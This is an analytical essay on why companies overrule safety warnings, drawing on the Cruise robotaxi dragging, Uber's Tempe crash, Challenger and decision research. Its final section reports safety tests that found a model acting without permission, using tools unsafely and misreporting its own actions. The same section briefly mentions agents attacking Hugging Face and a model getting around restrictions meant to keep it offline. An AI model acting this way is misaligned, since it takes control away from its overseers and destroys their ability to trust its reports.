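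Under Cruise's rules, a car that hit a pedestrian head-on would make an emergency stop and stay where it was, but after a side impact it would look for a place to stop in the outermost lane. The car in the October 2023 crash was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and moved the car forward.

The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that a driverless car is designed to reach after a fault or crash. Koopman points out that, despite its name, such a stop does not necessarily carry the lowest risk. The Cruise car had already stopped, and moving again was far more dangerous than blocking a lane.

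The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving. Remote workers in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to Cruise's later interview notes, one worker said they saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not interview the workers to check this. If the car had needed their approval to move, they would probably have kept it still, even though the software had misjudged the impact and the map was wrong. The decision to let the car move on its own was therefore the most important of the failures behind the dragging.

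The car's sensors also picked up evidence that she was still there. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side camera throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. When one wheel began to spin against her body, the software interpreted the difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor, according to Luu, and stopped the car for that reason. Without this second mistake, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

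### What the crash had in common with the known weaknesses

Neither the cars' difficulty in recognising children nor their trouble with large pits explains the crash. The woman was an adult, and the car had correctly classified her as a pedestrian half a minute before it hit her.

Exponent's analysis weakens the connection further. After a collision, the software treated pedestrians and unidentified objects the same, so Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a cause of the pullover. The software erred because it misjudged the woman's position. It could have made the same error with a child, whether or not it had classified the child correctly.

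The fault that had made Cruise's cars briefly lose track of children in simulations is a closer match, since on 2 October a car lost track of an adult. But following someone tumbling over a moving Nissan is much harder than following someone standing on a pavement, so fixing the simpler problem might have made no difference to the crash.

The weakness with children and the crash do both involve situations that call for caution. The Cruise car sped up near a woman who was crossing against the signal, and a car that mistook a child for an adult might similarly fail to slow down.

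Both also involved situations for which Cruise had little data. Its employees lacked examples of children falling over in the road. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that the software had not been trained on images of a person's legs sticking out from under the car. Ordinary driving provides few examples of either, even over many miles.

Most importantly, the car had no safety driver to compensate for the software's limits. If Cruise's managers had responded to the warnings about children by keeping safety drivers, the driver would very likely have prevented the dragging. The driver might also have braked when the Nissan hit the woman, though by Exponent's estimate probably too late to avoid her. The internal warnings therefore did not predict this crash well, but they were a good argument against removing safety drivers, which made the dragging possible.

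### Complaints and accidents before October

Some events that year were closer to what happened on 2 October. On 17 August, a week after the commission let Cruise charge for rides at all hours, one of its cars drove through a green light and hit a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, injuring a passenger in the Cruise car. As in October, the car had a green light but did not respond properly to something unusual nearby.

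In response, the DMV had Cruise halve its active fleet. This roughly halved the chance that a Cruise car would have a serious accident, but it did not change how the cars drove. Cruise also kept planning launches in other cities, including Los Angeles. The collision was a warning about unusual traffic situations in general, and it gave no evidence of what a car would do with a person underneath it.

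San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times over several months that driverless cars were blocking roads and getting in the way at emergency scenes. Relations between Cruise and the city were tense at the commission's public hearings. Koopman considers the incidents ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early.

The same complaints about blocked traffic may have contributed to the dragging. Koopman suspects that they led Cruise to program its cars to pull over immediately after a problem, though the published part of Exponent's report does not explain the choice. If he is right, Cruise responded to one warning in a way that created another danger. It could have reduced the obstruction more safely by letting a stopped car move only after a remote worker had checked around it.

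NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened its October investigation because it was concerned that Cruise's cars might not be exercising "appropriate caution around pedestrians in the roadway". The crash itself was one of the four incidents that prompted the investigation. The concern applies to how the car sped up towards the crosswalk, but not to the pullover. It is also unclear how much warning Cruise had, because NHTSA told the company about the investigation ten days after the crash and Quinn Emanuel does not date the other three incidents.

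The most relevant warning would be an internal one about moving a car after a collision, but neither investigation set out to look for one. Quinn Emanuel's review excluded Cruise's safety processes, and Exponent's excluded the company's wider safety systems and culture. Exponent did read Cruise documents that set out and justified where a car was allowed to pull over, but the details are blacked out. The documents at least show that pulling over after a collision was a deliberate design choice. Whoever wrote or approved the rule accepted that a car could drive away from some collisions without asking a human.

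### How the news reached Cruise's leaders

Contractors were the first to know about the dragging. They included the remote workers in Arizona and a contractor who went to the scene, where he saw blood and pieces of skin two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. He took more than 100 photographs and videos. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting them in the usual Slack channel, and he believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. Cruise's incident team initially classified the crash as minor, then changed the classification to major about two hours after the crash.

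The car's full video was ready at 2.14 am, but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until all the other data from the car had been processed, more than four hours later. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out from the remote-assistance records that the car had driven on after stopping, and at 3.45 am he posted this in a Slack channel with 77 employees. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car at the time, and Wood replied, "I believe so."

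More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where staff discussed the dragging. During the meeting, Gil West, the chief operating officer, messaged Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and five other senior leaders about the car's second movement. According to Luu, Vogt replied suggesting a simulation of what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful". West suspected that a Cruise car would never have hit the woman.

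The first news reports help explain this exchange. They had blamed Cruise without mentioning the Nissan, and executives had spent the night trying to correct them. One wrote that the company was "under siege". The executives were right about the Nissan, but that did not explain why their own car had moved.

### The decision to keep the fleet running

At 12.40 pm on 3 October, about 15 hours after the crash, engineers and safety staff showed the senior leaders a chart of the car's movements. They asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a "hot fix", a quick engineering solution to help its cars detect pedestrians underneath them or beyond their immediate surroundings. Vogt and West decided not to ground the fleet. Quinn Emanuel reports that they considered the data insufficient to justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall driving and safety record. Vogt reportedly called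 the crash an "edge case", or extremely rare event.

By this point the warning had got past every obstacle that stopped the complaint about Sydney. It was specific, came from the staff responsible for safety, and reached the chief executive in person. He and West considered it but found Cruise's record more persuasive.

Cruise described the crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles of driving. If the fleet drove another half a million miles in the next three weeks, a rate of one such injury per 5 million miles would give about a 10 per cent chance of another in that time. But one event is too few to establish a rate. The earlier rule for a clean record, r = 3/n, becomes r = 4.7/n after a single event, so Cruise's record was also consistent with almost one injury per million miles. At that rate, the chance of another within three weeks would be about 38 per cent. Only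 some of these injuries would involve dragging, so Vogt could reasonably consider an exact repeat unlikely.

A more serious weakness in his argument is that the driving record showed how often Cruise's cars hit people, while the engineers had discovered what a car might do afterwards. Millions of miles without hitting anyone had never tested that response. Until Cruise changed the software, another car could respond the same way to someone in a similar position.

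Vogt and West also had options short of a shutdown. They could have put safety drivers back in the cars, which required no new software, or programmed the cars to stay still after any contact with a possible pedestrian until a remote worker had checked. The second option would have blocked more lanes, and engineers would have needed time to test it. The update that Cruise eventually announced would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

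At a company meeting earlier that day, Cruise also struggled to treat the pullover as a fault. Staff preparing to brief NHTSA drafted the answer "We have not identified a fault in AV [autonomous vehicle] response" and planned to say that the fleet's status had not changed. But according to notes from the meeting, the deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly".

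### What regulators knew

In their first meetings with regulators, who could have overruled Vogt and West, Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. They planned to play the full video and wait for questions because they thought it would "speak for itself". Wood's internet connection kept failing, and NHTSA did not see the whole video clearly. The DMV later said Cruise had not shown it the dragging. According to Luu, a Cruise executive wrote afterwards that no regulator had "really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian".

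City officials watched the video without technical problems that afternoon, and one asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. But the city had no power over Cruise's permits. At least one regulator, NHTSA, received the full video on 3 October, within a day of the crash. It raised the dragging with Cruise ten days later.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise meant to mislead them. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. The omissions in Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse as a technical problem. NHTSA required a description of events after a crash, but Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both left out the dragging. Cruise included it in the 30-day report, after General Motors had urged the company to be more thorough.

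The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after Vogt and West decided to keep the fleet running. The DMV accused the company of concealing the pullover, and Koopman thinks this mattered more to the agency than the crash. Cruise then paused driverless operation everywhere, and on 2 November it recalled the software in 950 cars. Vogt resigned, and in December Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business a year later.

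## Why organisations discount warnings: experiments and accident studies

Complaints about Sydney got no further than a support desk, but news that a Cruise car had dragged a woman reached the chief executive, who kept the fleet running. Long before either case, researchers had studied why organisations lose or overrule bad news, mostly in offices, software projects and spaceflight. They offer five explanations: employees withhold bad news, managers disregard it, people mistake near misses for successes, repeated problems come to look normal, and decision-makers get poor feedback. Some rest on controlled experiments and others on close study of a single disaster. None of the researchers watched an AI company decide on a release, so applying their findings to AI companies is an inference.

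### Employees keep bad news to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about whether they raised concerns with their superiors. Thirty-four recalled an important problem they had not felt free to mention, and only about half usually felt comfortable speaking up. They most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor. The most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, which could damage relationships they valued.

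The 34 include anyone who had even one such occasion in their whole career, so the figure shows that the experience is common but does not measure what share of warnings employees keep to themselves. All the participants came from part-time MBA classes at one large urban university. They worked in fields such as consulting, financial services and advertising, where speaking up may carry different risks than it does for a software tester.

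NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three later studies in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. Two were surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. The third was a laboratory experiment, which is better suited than a survey to showing whether powerlessness causes silence or results from it.

In software projects, researchers call the reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect". In *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'*, Keil, Smith and colleagues ran an experiment on people's willingness to report trouble in an information systems project. The organisation's climate and "information asymmetry", meaning how much an employee knows that the manager does not, both significantly influenced that willingness. The researchers also observed that senior managers can take weeks, months or even years to fully realise that a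 large project has gone wrong.

AI testers often know things that others in the organisation don't. A tester who has had one disturbing conversation with a chatbot may be the only person who has seen it, and nobody will notice if the tester doesn't mention it. Warnings are also more likely to be lost when they have to pass through several people. If a tester, a team leader and a product manager each pass on four out of five concerns, only about half reach the person deciding on the release.

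Research on employee silence is convincing about workplaces in general, but the known AI failures add little evidence to it, since reporters mostly learned of the warnings at Google, Meta, X and OpenAI because somebody there had spoken up.

### Managers disregard bad news they hear

Managers sometimes ignore warnings, a response that researchers call the "deaf effect". *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) reports a role-playing experiment on it. Whether participants thought a warning was relevant depended heavily on the credibility of the person reporting it, and also on that person's gender. Those who thought it was relevant were willing to scale back the project.

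*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) describes a later laboratory experiment that also examined the reporter's role. Reporting problems is part of an auditor's job, but usually not that of a programmer from another team. Participants tended to ignore bad news from someone whose job did not include reporting it or whom they did not find credible. Who delivered the news affected how relevant it seemed and how risky the project seemed, which in turn affected the participants' decision. Men were less likely than women to perceive a risk and more willing to take one, so they were also more likely to ignore the warning.

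Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, described how managers who doubt the person reporting bad news, and already think failure unlikely, tend to regard the report as irrelevant and then ignore or overrule it. This is more common when managers overestimate their control over the project or believe their workplace is highly political. In a political workplace, a manager can explain away a warning as one team's attempt to harm another.

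Reliable sources deserve more weight, but a manager may rely on someone's job title instead of examining the evidence. Deepa Gupta had no role or reputation at Microsoft, but an engineer could still have checked her complaint.

However, having the right role does not ensure that a tester's warning will stop a release. Google's safety reviewers had the right role, but an executive reportedly overruled their assessment of Bard. OpenAI's expert testers also had it, but they could not say what was wrong with the GPT-4o update. The experiments are better at explaining why a manager might dismiss an outsider than at explaining either company's decision.

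An experiment can keep the bad news the same and change only who delivers it, which real companies almost never do. But participants playing a manager have not spent a year on the product, and they lose nothing by stopping it. Cuellar worked on all three studies, so independent replications would strengthen the evidence.

### Near misses look like successes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager's ratings were similar after a near miss and a success, but significantly different after a failure. Only chance separated the near miss from the failure, so the ratings largely reflected the manager's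 luck.

In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave participants data on how likely a failure was and asked them to make a risky choice. One of the two groups also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and people in that group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

A near miss should often raise a manager's estimate of the danger. Suppose a manager thinks a test programme is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and knows that near misses occur in 10 per cent of months in a safe programme and 40 per cent in a dangerous one. After a month with a near miss, the chance that the programme is dangerous rises from 50 to 80 per cent. After a month without one, it falls to 40 per cent. A manager who counts the near miss as a success lowers the estimate when it should rise.

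Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied how near misses affect decisions about hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

The wording of an incident report can therefore matter. When a Cruise car stopped just short of a construction pit with workers inside, an engineer could truthfully have written either that the car avoided the pit or that it came within inches of the workers. The first makes the car sound safe, while a reader of the second is more likely to ask what would have happened if the car had been going slightly faster.

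This explanation has some of the best experimental support of the five, because the effect appeared among professionals as well as students and with several kinds of hazard. But the participants were making a single choice about an imaginary situation. Engineers in a company can investigate a near miss for weeks and argue about it with their managers, which might correct the first impression or entrench it.

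### Repeated problems come to look normal

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years examining NASA's records and interviewing participants. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains why engineers and managers had kept accepting damage to these seals.

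The engineers first found hot gas damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any. They investigated, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin and a second seal behind the first, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Later shuttles also came back safely. Each time, NASA came to expect the latest damage, so similar or slightly worse damage on the next flight caused less concern. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance".

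In her account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules and believed that the shuttle was safe to fly. The popular explanation is instead that managers knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. If she is right, a company cannot prevent the same problem just by hiring more honest managers.

Unusually cold weather was forecast the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation during a conference call. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

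Normally a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, later testified that this time his side had to prove that launching was unsafe. This reversed burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because a launch that would have been stopped for lack of proof that it was safe can then go ahead.

Vaughan was more sympathetic to NASA's managers than Boisjoly was. The managers demanded numbers to support the engineers' worry, as they usually did for technical claims. But the worry rested partly on judgement, and the engineers' data seemed contradictory because O-rings had been damaged on a warm flight as well as a cold one. To the engineers, the demand for numbers made it nearly impossible to stop the launch.

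Better use of the existing data would have helped the engineers. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all 24 earlier flights. It found O-ring damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been 35 in 10,626, or about one in 300. The engineers' charts had concentrated on flights with damage, and the link between cold and damage was hard to see without the undamaged warm flights.

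Vaughan studied one agency and one disaster, so her book cannot show how often organisations accept repeated problems without coming to harm. But NASA's loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a second example. Pieces of insulating foam had struck shuttles on many flights before one fatally damaged Columbia. The investigating board found that engineers had again had to prove the situation unsafe.

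Executives at AI companies have placed a similar burden of proof on the case for stopping. Cruise's leaders kept their cars running because they considered the data insufficient to justify a shutdown, and OpenAI's leaders treated good scores as a reason to launch unless the testers' doubts outweighed them. These decisions resemble the one made the night before Challenger's launch more than those made in the preceding years. Showing that a fault had come to look normal would require a series of internal reviews in which staff repeatedly accepted it.

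### Decision-makers get poor feedback

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argued that accidents can happen even when no part of a system breaks. For example, a working thermostat mounted above an oven may switch off the heating in a cold house because the oven's heat gives it a misleading reading of the house's temperature.

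In Leveson's model, a controller needs a goal, a way to act, an accurate picture of the thing it controls, and feedback to keep that picture up to date. The controller may be a device, a manager or a regulator. OpenAI's decision to release the April 2025 update to GPT-4o can be drawn as a loop of this kind:

1. OpenAI's leaders form a picture of how the update behaves.
2. Based on that picture, they decide to launch, delay, limit or withdraw it.
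3. Engineers carry out the decision, which determines who can use the update.
4. The update answers those users, helping some and flattering others.
5. Test scores, ratings, testers' remarks and complaints return to the leaders, who revise their picture and decide again.

The feedback in the fifth step included no test for sycophancy and scored flattery too highly. Detailed complaints from the public came too late to prevent the release. The leaders had a reasonable goal and the power to delay the update, but they misjudged it until they received those complaints.

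Regulators decide what companies may do, but they can act only on dangers they know about. They could suspend Cruise's permit, for example, but the company's early written reports did not mention that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

Leveson's model is a method of analysis, and researchers cannot test it as directly as the claim that people misjudge near misses. After almost any accident, an investigator can point to some information that would have helped. The model is more useful before a release, when a company can ask which dangers would produce no feedback, but it does not predict whether managers will believe the feedback they receive.

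### Uber's self-driving programme in March 2018

The best-documented AI case for comparing these explanations is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Five days earlier, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, had sent an 890-word email to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and six other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) first reported the email and published its text.

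Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the backup driver's behaviour or the technology. He said a car was damaged nearly every other day in February and that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles", as the news site MyJoyOnline quoted him. Backup drivers had to take control every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. These rates imply between 5,000 and 15,000 takeovers for every collision. Many of those takeovers probably prevented nothing serious, but the programme clearly depended on attentive drivers.

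He also proposed that Uber put two people in each car again, cut the fleet by up to 85 per cent and stop testing after every accident until it had investigated. He wrote that the unit needed to establish a culture "rooted in safety", according to Fortune (2018). His email was specific, and he sent it to people who could have changed the programme.

Miller had already reported a similar problem in November 2017 and been told that such incidents "happen all of the time", according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018), a summary of The Information's investigation. In his March email he complained that Uber had ignored or failed to investigate several incidents promptly, including one in which a car drove on a pavement.

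Uber's executives received the email on a Tuesday, and Uber was still testing when the crash killed Herzberg that Sunday night. They had little time to check Miller's figures or reorganise the programme, but they could have paused it, since Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city the day after the crash. The November report also weakens the defence that the warning came too late.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the main independent evidence. None of its 19 findings mentions Miller's email, but several cover the same subjects.

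| Subject | Miller, March 2018 | NTSB, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Damage to a car nearly every other day in February | 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months; another vehicle hit the test car in 33 |
| Backup drivers | Uber had apparently not vetted or trained several of them properly | The driver's training was not a factor, but Uber's supervision was inadequate |
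| People in each car | Uber should return to two | Removing the second person made testing less safe |
| Handling of risk | Uber had not promptly investigated several incidents | Uber's procedures for assessing risk were inadequate |

The accident figures are hard to reconcile. Miller's rate implies about 13 cases of damage in February, but the NTSB counted an average of two crashes or incidents a month. The NTSB included only those in self-driving mode, and Miller may also have counted damage that happened while people were driving. An executive who saw only a count like the NTSB's could have concluded that other motorists were the main problem.

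The cause of Herzberg's death matched Miller's concerns about drivers and technology more closely. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and discarded her earlier path each time. When it recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for a second so that the driver could take over. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

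The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and failure to guard against inattention had contributed. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture (the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation manages danger). Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, called the actions of the car and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem", as quoted in IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

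Miller spoke up twice, so silence does not explain what happened to his warning. It may help explain why nobody stopped the driver. Uber encouraged drivers to report colleagues who broke its rules, but in autumn 2017 it reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, so a driver watching television had nobody beside her to object or report her.

The deaf effect is a plausible explanation for the response to Miller, but nobody has published the executives' reasoning. He worked in operations, and Uber had no safety department whose job was to report bad news. The experiments suggest that managers would have taken the same message more seriously from someone with that role. Or the executives may have believed him but not acted fast enough. Hindsight bias may make his email look more decisive now than it did that Tuesday.

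Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, blamed overconfidence for the removal of the second person. He wrote that Uber had decided it did not need one partly because "everything was going so well". Dillon and Tinsley's participants judged near misses in a similar way. Uber said that a new tablet had made it easier for one person to record the car's mistakes, and that using one person per car allowed it to test more cars.

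The reply that incidents "happen all of the time" is the strongest sign that Uber had come to regard problems as normal. Miller was alarmed by how often incidents happened, but whoever replied apparently found their frequency reassuring. Still, a single remark is much weaker evidence than the years of reviews that Vaughan examined.

Poor feedback is the best-supported explanation in this case. Uber filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy, usually after someone reported a possible violation, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that Uber had checked the recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash, who had completed the same route 73 times.

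Some parts of the company also didn't learn what others knew, or learned it and didn't act on it. Uber's drivers routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and instructors used motorised dummies to prepare them for it. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, yet the software's designers had made no provision for such pedestrians. After the crash, Uber changed the software and simulated the same situation. The new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

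Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, with two people in each car and a camera system that alerted them and a supervisor when the driver looked away. It also gave every employee in the unit a formal way to report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

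## Hindsight, false alarms and releases that warnings did stop

Few people outside Uber would have heard of Robbie Miller's email to its executives if a car had not killed Elaine Herzberg five days later. Sydney, Bard, the GPT-4o update and Cruise's robotaxis also attracted reporters and lawyers after something had gone wrong. People who search the records of a failed product nearly always find that somebody had complained. The most serious objection to saying that the companies should have listened is that successful products may have drawn just as many complaints before release, in which case a complaint is of little use to the person deciding whether to release a product.

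Suppose testers and users raise 30 different worries about every release, good or bad, and each worry has an independent 10 per cent chance of loosely resembling whatever goes wrong later. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 per cent, even though the worries predict nothing. A journalist who investigated only failures would find a "warning" almost every time.

The hindsight objection is weaker when a warning closely matches the later failure. Many remarks about tone could seem to predict a flattering chatbot, but few would describe one that insists on an out-of-date fact and accuses the user of spreading disinformation, as one of the Indian complaints did. The objection also doesn't excuse how a company handled a warning. Microsoft's support worker apparently did not know that the Sydney trial existed, which was a weakness whether or not the post predicted anything. But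 nobody can work out from failures alone how often companies are wrong to overrule their testers.

### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, participants read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read that one of the outcomes had occurred, a different one for each group.

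| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without knowing the outcome | Average estimate by people told that this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Gurkha victory | 21 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12 per cent | 27 per cent |

Only one of these endings could be true, but each seemed more likely to the people who believed it. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and their estimates were still too high. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the description people considered relevant. A reader who knows that GPT-4o flattered its users will likewise notice the testers' remark that it felt "slightly off" and overlook everything else that OpenAI's staff said about the update.

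A later experiment, reported in Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), is closer to a release decision. Participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who did not know whether a flood would follow, 24 per cent thought the city should pay. Of those told that a flood had occurred, 57 per cent found the city negligent for not paying. The city had the same evidence beforehand in both cases.

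Hindsight distorts vague warnings more than precise ones. Cruise's employees had written down how often they expected a car to drive into a construction pit, and a later accident wouldn't change the meaning of that estimate. But a warning like "slightly off" is so vague that anyone who knows what happened next can read it as a description of flattery.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described a related problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Before Japan attacked the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941, American officials were reading Japan's coded diplomatic messages and had many other signs of a coming war. Wohlstetter argued that they missed the attack because the relevant signals were mixed with a much larger number of irrelevant or contradictory ones, which she called noise. In September, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the locations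 of ships in Pearl Harbor. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, including Manila, so the purpose of the request was less obvious then than it seems now. The army in Hawaii had also gone on alert in June 1940 for an attack that never came.

Her argument fits the complaint from India well, because to a support worker, Deepa Gupta's post was one odd message among many. It is a poor fit for Cruise, where engineers reported the dragging directly to the company's leaders, who did not have to pick it out from other messages.

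### How much a tester's warning is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can show how seriously to take a flag from testers who are sometimes wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of a company's updates have a serious fault, and that testers flag 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, the testers would flag 30 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, 125 in total. The chance that a flagged update is faulty is therefore 30/125, or 24 per cent.

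About three flags in four are false alarms, but a flag still raises the chance of a serious fault almost fivefold. An update that the testers don't flag has only a 2.3 per cent chance of being faulty. An executive who has seen a few false alarms may stop paying attention to flags, which would be a mistake.

Whether to block a flagged update depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let H be the harm from releasing a faulty update and D the cost of a delay. Releasing the flagged update costs 0.24H on average, and blocking it costs D, assuming that the delay is long enough to find and fix the fault. Blocking is the better choice if:

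H > D/0.24 ≈ 4.2D

A company can therefore be right to hold back an update that is probably fine. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, however.

| Change to the example | Chance that a flagged update is faulty | Harm needed to justify blocking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 per cent | 4.2 times the cost of delay |
| Testers flag 2 per cent of sound updates | 61 per cent | 1.6 times |
| Testers flag 40 per cent of sound updates | 7 per cent | 13.7 times |
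| Only 1 per cent of updates are faulty | 6 per cent | 17.5 times |

OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers disliked earlier updates, and the second and third rows show why that matters. If its testers rarely complain, the company should have blocked the April 2025 update unless the likely harm was small, but if they complain about nearly half of all good updates, its decision is much easier to defend.

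A delay also mainly costs the company, while users suffer much of the harm from a release. If the company expected to bear only a quarter of that harm, through lost customers, lawsuits and repairs, and ignored the rest, it would not block the update in the first row unless the total harm was nearly 17 times the cost of delay.

A good A/B test result, like the one OpenAI had in April 2025, should reassure an executive only if sound updates are more likely than faulty ones to get it. Suppose the serious fault is sycophancy and users enjoy being flattered, so that the test favours 80 per cent of sycophantic updates and 60 per cent of sound ones. Among the 125 flagged updates, 24 of the 30 faulty ones and 57 of the 95 sound ones would do well. A good result would therefore raise the chance of a fault from 24 per cent to about 30 per cent (24 out of 81). If the test had measured the harm and favoured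 only 20 per cent of faulty updates, a good result would have lowered the chance to under 10 per cent.

This calculation assumes that testers and users respond independently to any given update, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real percentages. It still shows that an executive could not simply treat satisfied users' ratings as cancelling out the testers' doubts without first knowing how a flattering update usually scored.

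Blocking a flagged update also costs more than investigating it for a few days. Suppose a short check costs a tenth as much as a full delay (D) and reliably reveals any fault, so the company delays only the 24 per cent of flagged updates that are faulty. Checking first then costs 0.1D + 0.24D = 0.34D on average, which is less than the expected cost of releasing the update unchecked if a faulty release would cause harm of more than about 1.4D. Under those assumptions, a warning can justify a check even if the testers are wrong most of the time.

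### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The warning came from the company's own safety tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had or had not done.

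Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Journal did not name them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* pointed out. But the finding was far more specific than a feeling that something was off, because it described particular kinds of behaviour and OpenAI could compare the new model's results with those of a model already in use.

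The same tests also showed that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy", meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. A model that keeps trying is more useful, but it may also keep going when it should stop and ask. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Alignment is how far a model acts as people intend. Jain added that the company set a particularly high bar for models it released to users.

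In April 2025 OpenAI's leaders had faced a similar choice between measured benefits and a possible fault in the model's behaviour, and had chosen the benefits. This time somebody had also measured the fault. The person responsible for safety systems could show that the model had not met a standard, so the argument did not depend on whether executives trusted a tester's taste.

The company was also under much more pressure to be careful. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and on 20 September a different model had got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline during training. Altman had publicly backed calls for slower development. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome, which suggests it took the results seriously. It is impossible to tell whether the same results would have stopped a launch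 if the company had been under less pressure.

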